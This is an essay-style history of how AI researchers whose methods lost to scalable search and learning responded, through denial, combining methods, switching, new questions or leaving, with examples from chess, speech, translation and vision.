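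A record can jump even when a new method has improved gradually, if the test leaves the method out until it is already good. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the example of crossing the Atlantic. Aeroplanes became faster and flew farther every year after 1903, but none could cross without stopping until 1919. The first to do so was about four times as fast as the record-holding ocean liner.

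Something similar probably happened with AlexNet. Convolutional networks had been improving on handwritten digits and other small tasks since 1989, but none of this progress appeared in ImageNet results until a network could train on more than a million photographs.

Grace points out that people who followed the speed and range of early rockets could have predicted the jump that came with the first intercontinental missiles. Predicting a similar jump in AI would have required regular tests of methods that were still losing, and few such results exist. In Edinburgh's comparison of English–German translation systems, the only neural result before the crossover is from 2015, when the neural system trailed the best statistical one by 3.1 BLEU points. A year later, a different group's neural system led by 2.6.

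## How the researchers whose methods lost responded

Sutton describes only one reaction, that of chess researchers who had relied on human knowledge. He writes that they "were not good losers" after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and that they dismissed brute force as neither a general strategy nor the way people play. He names none of them, but some researchers did say such things. Others combined their older methods with the new general ones, switched to the new methods, worked on problems the new methods had not solved, or left the field.

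### Denying that the result counted

John McCarthy fits Sutton's description best. His students' selective program had lost the telegraph match against Moscow 30 years before Deep Blue's win. Weeks after that win, McCarthy (1997), in *AI as Sport*, used an old comparison between chess and Drosophila, the fruit fly that geneticists breed for experiments. He wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding flies for racing, which would have produced some science but mainly very fast flies.

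McCarthy accepted that programs had improved when they stopped rejecting moves, but he complained that programmers had dropped methods that harder problems would need, such as dividing a position into parts. He imagined a chessboard 32 squares wide, on which people would play almost as well as before but programs could no longer search deeply. If this board offered 140 moves per turn instead of 35, for example, a search four plies deep would reach 256 times as many positions.

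McCarthy also blamed the weakness of Go programs on their inability to divide the board into parts, a step he called absolutely necessary. Go programs struggled with several fights at once for years, but AlphaGo Zero became stronger than any human player without being programmed to divide the board. McCarthy was right that champion-level chess needed far less computation than Deep Blue used, as later programs showed.

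The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said in 1996 that he used to think chess required thought, but now realised that a machine could bypass thinking, as one can fly without flapping wings (quoted in Ensmenger, 2011, *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*). The AI researcher McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, used the same image to argue the opposite, since an aeroplane really does fly. He admitted telling his students a year earlier that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. He thought Deep Blue had little intelligence because it could do only one thing, but he rejected the argument that blind search cannot be intelligent, pointing out that a single brain cell shows no intelligence either.

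Some of the complaints came from researchers whose own programs had won. In 1989 Mikhail Donskoy and Jonathan Schaeffer described the dominance of deep search as AI's "fall from grace". Donskoy had helped write Kaissa, the full-width program that won the first world computer chess championship, and Schaeffer's program Phoenix had tied for first place in 1986. Marsland, whose selective program Awit never did better than a shared second place, was more generous. He wrote in 1991 that chess had discredited everyone who had claimed human thought was superior to mechanical methods, but that the AI community was still reluctant to accept this.

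The objections Sutton reports were real, but he dates them too late. Selective programs had stopped winning championships well before 1997, so few researchers could have lost to Deep Blue in the way he describes.

Reviewers could do more harm than commentators because they could keep a method out of print. In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, Jelinek (2009) quotes an anonymous review of his IBM group's first results in statistical translation, submitted to the 1988 COLING conference. The reviewer wrote that everyone had recognised the approach as mistaken by 1950, and that "The crude force of computers is not science." Jelinek calls this a rejection, but *Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models*, by Hall, Jurafsky and Manning, lists a paper on statistical translation by the IBM group among those published at COLING that year, so the conference seems to have published the work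 despite the review.

Yann LeCun had a similar experience in computer vision in 2012, months before AlexNet's win. Reviewers for CVPR, the field's main conference, gave very low scores to his group's paper on labelling every part of a scene. LeCun withdrew it and wrote to the organisers that the method beat all published results on three standard image collections and ran about ten times faster than competing methods. He complained that the reviewers had treated the lack of hand-crafted features as a weakness, and said he would stop submitting to vision conferences. AlexNet's developers later recalled that the reviewers had wanted insight into how to design a vision system. A machine-learning conference published the paper that summer, and in 2015 CVPR invited LeCun to give a plenary talk.

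### Combining the two methods

Hans Berliner had strong reasons to distrust full-width search. He had named the horizon effect in 1973, and his backgammon program relied on evaluation with almost no search. But when he returned to chess, he built Hitech, which combined full-width search with extensive chess knowledge. Before each move, one part of the program selected the patterns relevant to the current position, and special hardware then checked for them in every position the search reached.

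The best-known joke about the losing side suggests that speech researchers did not want such a compromise. In its usual form, Jelinek says that his speech recogniser improves every time he fires a linguist. Wikiquote's *Fred Jelinek* notes that the wording, date and context are uncertain, and that Jelinek remembered it as "Anytime a linguist leaves the group the recognition rate goes up". According to the obituary *very sad news* (2010), he more or less denied in his 2009 award speech that any such thing had happened.

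The printed speech describes a milder parting. IBM's managers had lent the speech group three linguists, who returned to their old department around 1978, when the group moved from artificial sentences to office correspondence. One had promised to "just make a little grammar" but never did, so the group counted three-word sequences instead. Jelinek and his colleagues were still sure a grammar would work better. In 1987 they commissioned a collection of parsed sentences from the University of Lancaster, and the work that followed led to SPATTER, the parser that beat IBM's hand-written grammar.

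Memoirs by winners need checking too. Jelinek remembers Dragon as clearly the best recogniser in DARPA's speech programme of the 1970s, although it was not among the finalists. Sutton's account of that contest is closer to Jelinek's memory than to the published results.

### Switching

Kenneth Church, who had studied ambiguous grammars at MIT, switched to statistical methods earlier than most. Liberman (2010), in *Fred Jelinek*, recalls suggesting in the late 1970s that Church add probabilities to the grammar in his dissertation. Church replied by quoting one of his professors: "If you need to count higher than one, you've made a mistake." By 1988 he had published a statistical tagger.

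Others took longer to change their minds. In *Remembering Fred Jelinek*, a collection of tributes (Chelba, 2010), Bob Moore says that he heard Jelinek speak in 1984 and was sure Jelinek's approach could not be useful. About five years later he began meeting Jelinek at DARPA's workshops, and he gradually adopted statistical methods. Fernando Pereira also had doubts at first. Jelinek later doubted Pereira's new way to represent speech recognisers until experiments succeeded. According to Brown University's *charniak gets lifetime award* (2011), Eugene Charniak, whose learned parser led the field in 2000, said that he and many others had followed a "false track" by relying on logic.

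Most people who write tributes and receive awards adapted successfully, so their memories do not show how common switching was. To measure the change across the field, Hall and colleagues used a collection of about 12,500 papers to track topics from 1978 to 2006. They used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same papers. It treats each paper as a mixture of topics, such as 60% parsing and 40% translation. They ran it with 100 topics and kept the 36 they found relevant, then chose typical words for ten more and ran it again. A topic's strength in a given year is its average share of that year's papers.

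Work on probabilistic models began to increase in 1988, while work on meaning declined steeply from 1978 to 2001. Hall and colleagues looked at the ten papers from 1988 that best fitted the new statistical topics. Six dealt with speech or had authors who had published on it, so speech researchers apparently brought these methods to the study of text. Only one of the ten appeared at ACL, the field's main conference.

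The shares add up to 100%, so a topic's share can fall because other work grew, even if nobody abandoned the topic. They also don't show whether existing researchers changed their methods or newcomers arrived. In 2012 Ashton Anderson, Dan McFarland and Dan Jurafsky followed individual authors and found that the US government's evaluations of 1989 to 1994 had brought new researchers into the field, so newcomers account for part of the change.

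Girshick and colleagues report that vision researchers vigorously debated AlexNet's result at the 2012 ImageNet workshop. The doubters' main question was whether it would carry over to detecting objects in the PASCAL VOC images, and R-CNN showed within about a year that it did.

Dominique Cardon, Jean-Philippe Cointet and Antoine Mazières describe the same workshop in *Neurons Spike Back* (2018), a history based on interviews and citation records. A vision researcher told them that his colleagues had seen ten years of ingenuity and fine-tuning swept aside. Cardon and colleagues argue that the designer's job also changed, from writing the rules that led from input to output to supplying examples of both and letting the machine find the rules.

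### Turning to questions the new method left open

Donald Michie was more interested in knowledge people could read than in winning chess tournaments. He argued that people could safely rely on an automatic system only if they could follow its reasons. His colleague Alen Shapiro developed a program that derived rules for chess endgames from examples, in a form a player could understand. McCarthy complained that Newborn's history of computer chess left out such work because it was not aimed at tournaments.

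The programmer who wanted to keep Stockfish's hand-written evaluation raised a similar concern in the 2023 forum discussion with syzygy and Corbit. He asked how even Magnus Carlsen, rated about 2850, could improve by playing an opponent rated 3500. He also said that neural networks had taken the pleasure out of programming and that he would concentrate on teaching.

By 2011 Church thought his own side had won too completely. In *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (Church, 2011), he recalls that he and his allies had only wanted statistical methods to have a place in the field, and that there was now little room for anything else. He urged teachers to explain the old objections to these methods, such as Noam Chomsky's point that n-gram models miss links between distant words. In "The dogs that chased the cat are tired", a trigram model has to predict "are" from "the cat", which suggests "is".

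Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made another argument, about programs that answer "yes" when a weighted sum of their inputs is greater than a threshold t. Suppose such a program has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and must answer "yes" when exactly one of them is 1 and "no" otherwise. Each weight must then be greater than t, but their sum must not be. Since the answer is "no" when both inputs are 0, t cannot be negative. Two numbers greater than t add up to more than 2t, which is at least t, so no weights can work.

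Both objections were correct, but researchers overcame them with more powerful learning programs instead of returning to hand-written rules. A network with a hidden layer can solve Minsky and Papert's problem, and attention can link words at any distance.

Church also suggested that the field swings between theory and data about every 20 years, and that theory might return in the 2010s. He admitted that he had drawn the curve showing these swings to make a point. He expected translation programs to use increasingly rich linguistic representations, and the best English–German systems did so until neural networks overtook them in 2016. A later essay, *future of computational linguistics (2021)*, describes research communities that shrink almost to extinction and then grow again. Neural network research is a clear example, but hand-written grammars have not revived as a regular 20-year swing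 would predict.

Large language models prompted researchers to look again for open questions. In *Has It All Been Solved?* (2023), Oana Ignat and colleagues, many of them students, listed 45 research directions in 14 areas. Others started the BabyLM Challenge, a contest in learning from less data that was first held in 2023. It limits training text to 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear by the age of about 13. On its tests, the winning design beat models that had trained on trillions of words.

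### Leaving, and working without enough computing

The best-documented departures are those of people whose methods won. Robert Mercer and Peter Brown left IBM in 1993 for the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies, which Jelinek says eventually employed at least ten former members of the speech group. People who left because their methods had lost seldom wrote about it, so nobody knows how many left.

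Researchers have described the latest change while it was still happening. John Pavlus interviewed 19 current and former language researchers for an oral history that *Quanta Magazine* published in 2025. One was Chris Callison-Burch, who had shown in 2006 how misleading BLEU scores could be. When he got early access to GPT-3, he tried it on his recent students' dissertation topics and concluded that he could reproduce five years of a student's work in about a month. He described this as a career crisis, although he stayed in the field.

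Sireesh Gururaja and colleagues interviewed 26 researchers in natural language processing for a 2023 study. The participants recognised cycles from earlier changes of method, but thought the new benchmark culture and the reliance on shared software were unprecedented. Interview studies this small can show how researchers explain their choices, but not how many changed topic or left.

Access to computing has also become a problem. In 2024 Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions, and about two thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing resources at three or less out of five. The team also showed that a language model with a billion weights could be trained on four graphics processors in 18 days, where the original training had needed 64 processors for three days. Academic groups can therefore still study pretraining, but only with models far smaller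 than the best commercial ones.

Naomi Saphra and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that translation researchers had faced a similar gap in the 2000s, when Google trained on far more text than any university could process. They expected such gaps to close as hardware got cheaper, and advised researchers without large computers to work on evaluation and data in the meantime. Their argument defends small-scale research using Sutton's premise that the cost of computation keeps falling.

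### Funders, shared tests and companies

John Pierce of Bell Labs showed how much influence one funder could have. In 1969, three years after chairing the ALPAC committee on translation, he published the letter "Whither Speech Recognition?". According to the summary reproduced by IEEE (2021), general-purpose recognition was far away and special-purpose recognition was severely limited. Pierce wrote that a typical project had been "an experience, not an experiment", and compared the field's appeal to that of schemes for extracting gold from the sea.

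Furui (2015), in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, writes that Pierce's letter led Bell Labs to stop its speech research, which resumed a few years later under a visitor from the Japanese company NTT. Liberman says that Pierce's interventions halted most American research in speech recognition and translation. But DARPA began its large speech programme only two years after the letter, so the halt was far from complete.

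Pierce also argued that a machine could not transcribe ordinary speech without a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of English. He was partly right, since the most accurate speech recognisers of 2026 contain large language models. But he was wrong to think that engineers should wait for scientists to explain that knowledge.

Liberman argues that shared tests answered Pierce's criticism. If every group used the same recordings and an automatic score fixed in advance, nobody could hide a failure behind an impressive demonstration. Many researchers complained at first that the frequent tests felt like being back in kindergarten. But the tests made it easy for newcomers to join, and the steady gains gave DARPA a reason to keep funding the work. The tests also brought Moore and other sceptics into regular contact with the people whose methods were winning.

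Funders could also discourage work on a test they found embarrassing. In the 1970s McCarthy explained to a DARPA manager how a student's chess program helped with recognising complex patterns in general. The manager accepted this but asked that the student not acknowledge DARPA's support.

Chess programmers depended less on such support because they had tournaments, ratings and cheap programs. Ensmenger notes that Microchess, from 1976, fitted into 1,024 bytes of memory, and that a version for home computers sold more than 50,000 copies. He argues that tournaments made deep search attractive, partly because it showed measurable progress when AI badly needed it, and that this drew effort away from more general ideas. His 2011 judgement that computer chess had led to nothing further was premature, since AlphaZero later used a single learning method for chess, shogi and Go.

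Selective search survived for a long time in chess tournaments, which showed that a shared test alone did not make researchers change methods quickly. Companies could support a new method during such a delay. According to Jelinek, IBM took up speech recognition partly because it feared that customers would soon have all the computing power they needed, and speech recognition would use a lot of it. IBM therefore had a commercial reason to support a computationally demanding method that most other laboratories ignored.

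Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed 480 language researchers in 2022, and about three quarters thought that private companies had too much influence over the field. Only 17% agreed that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, although the respondents had guessed that 47% would. Researchers may have felt more pressure to follow the winning method because they overestimated how many colleagues believed in it.

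### Which objections held up

Later evidence weakened the claim that statistics could never capture grammar. In 1957 Chomsky argued that any statistical model would treat "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse as equally remote from English, because neither had ever occurred. In 2000 Pereira, by then a convert to statistical methods, tested this with a simple model trained on newspaper text. The model sorted words into hidden classes, so it could use similar word pairs to estimate the probability of a pair absent from its training text. It rated the grammatical sentence about 200,000 times as probable as the reversed one.

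The objection that the new methods explained little about people has held up better. In 1958 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Clifford Shaw wanted a chess program to choose good moves for the right reasons, and Deep Blue's search does little to explain how a grandmaster thinks. But this objection concerns the purpose of research, so a faster or stronger program cannot settle it.

Later evidence supports the claim that systems with built-in knowledge need less training data. In translation, speech recognition and vision, the older systems did better than their successors when data was scarce.

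The evidence on reliability is mixed. KataGo and Whisper made some strange mistakes, but hand-built systems such as the English Resource Grammar failed often too. Hand-built systems had the advantage that a person could usually find the faulty rule, whereas KataGo's developer had to add training examples of each new attack.
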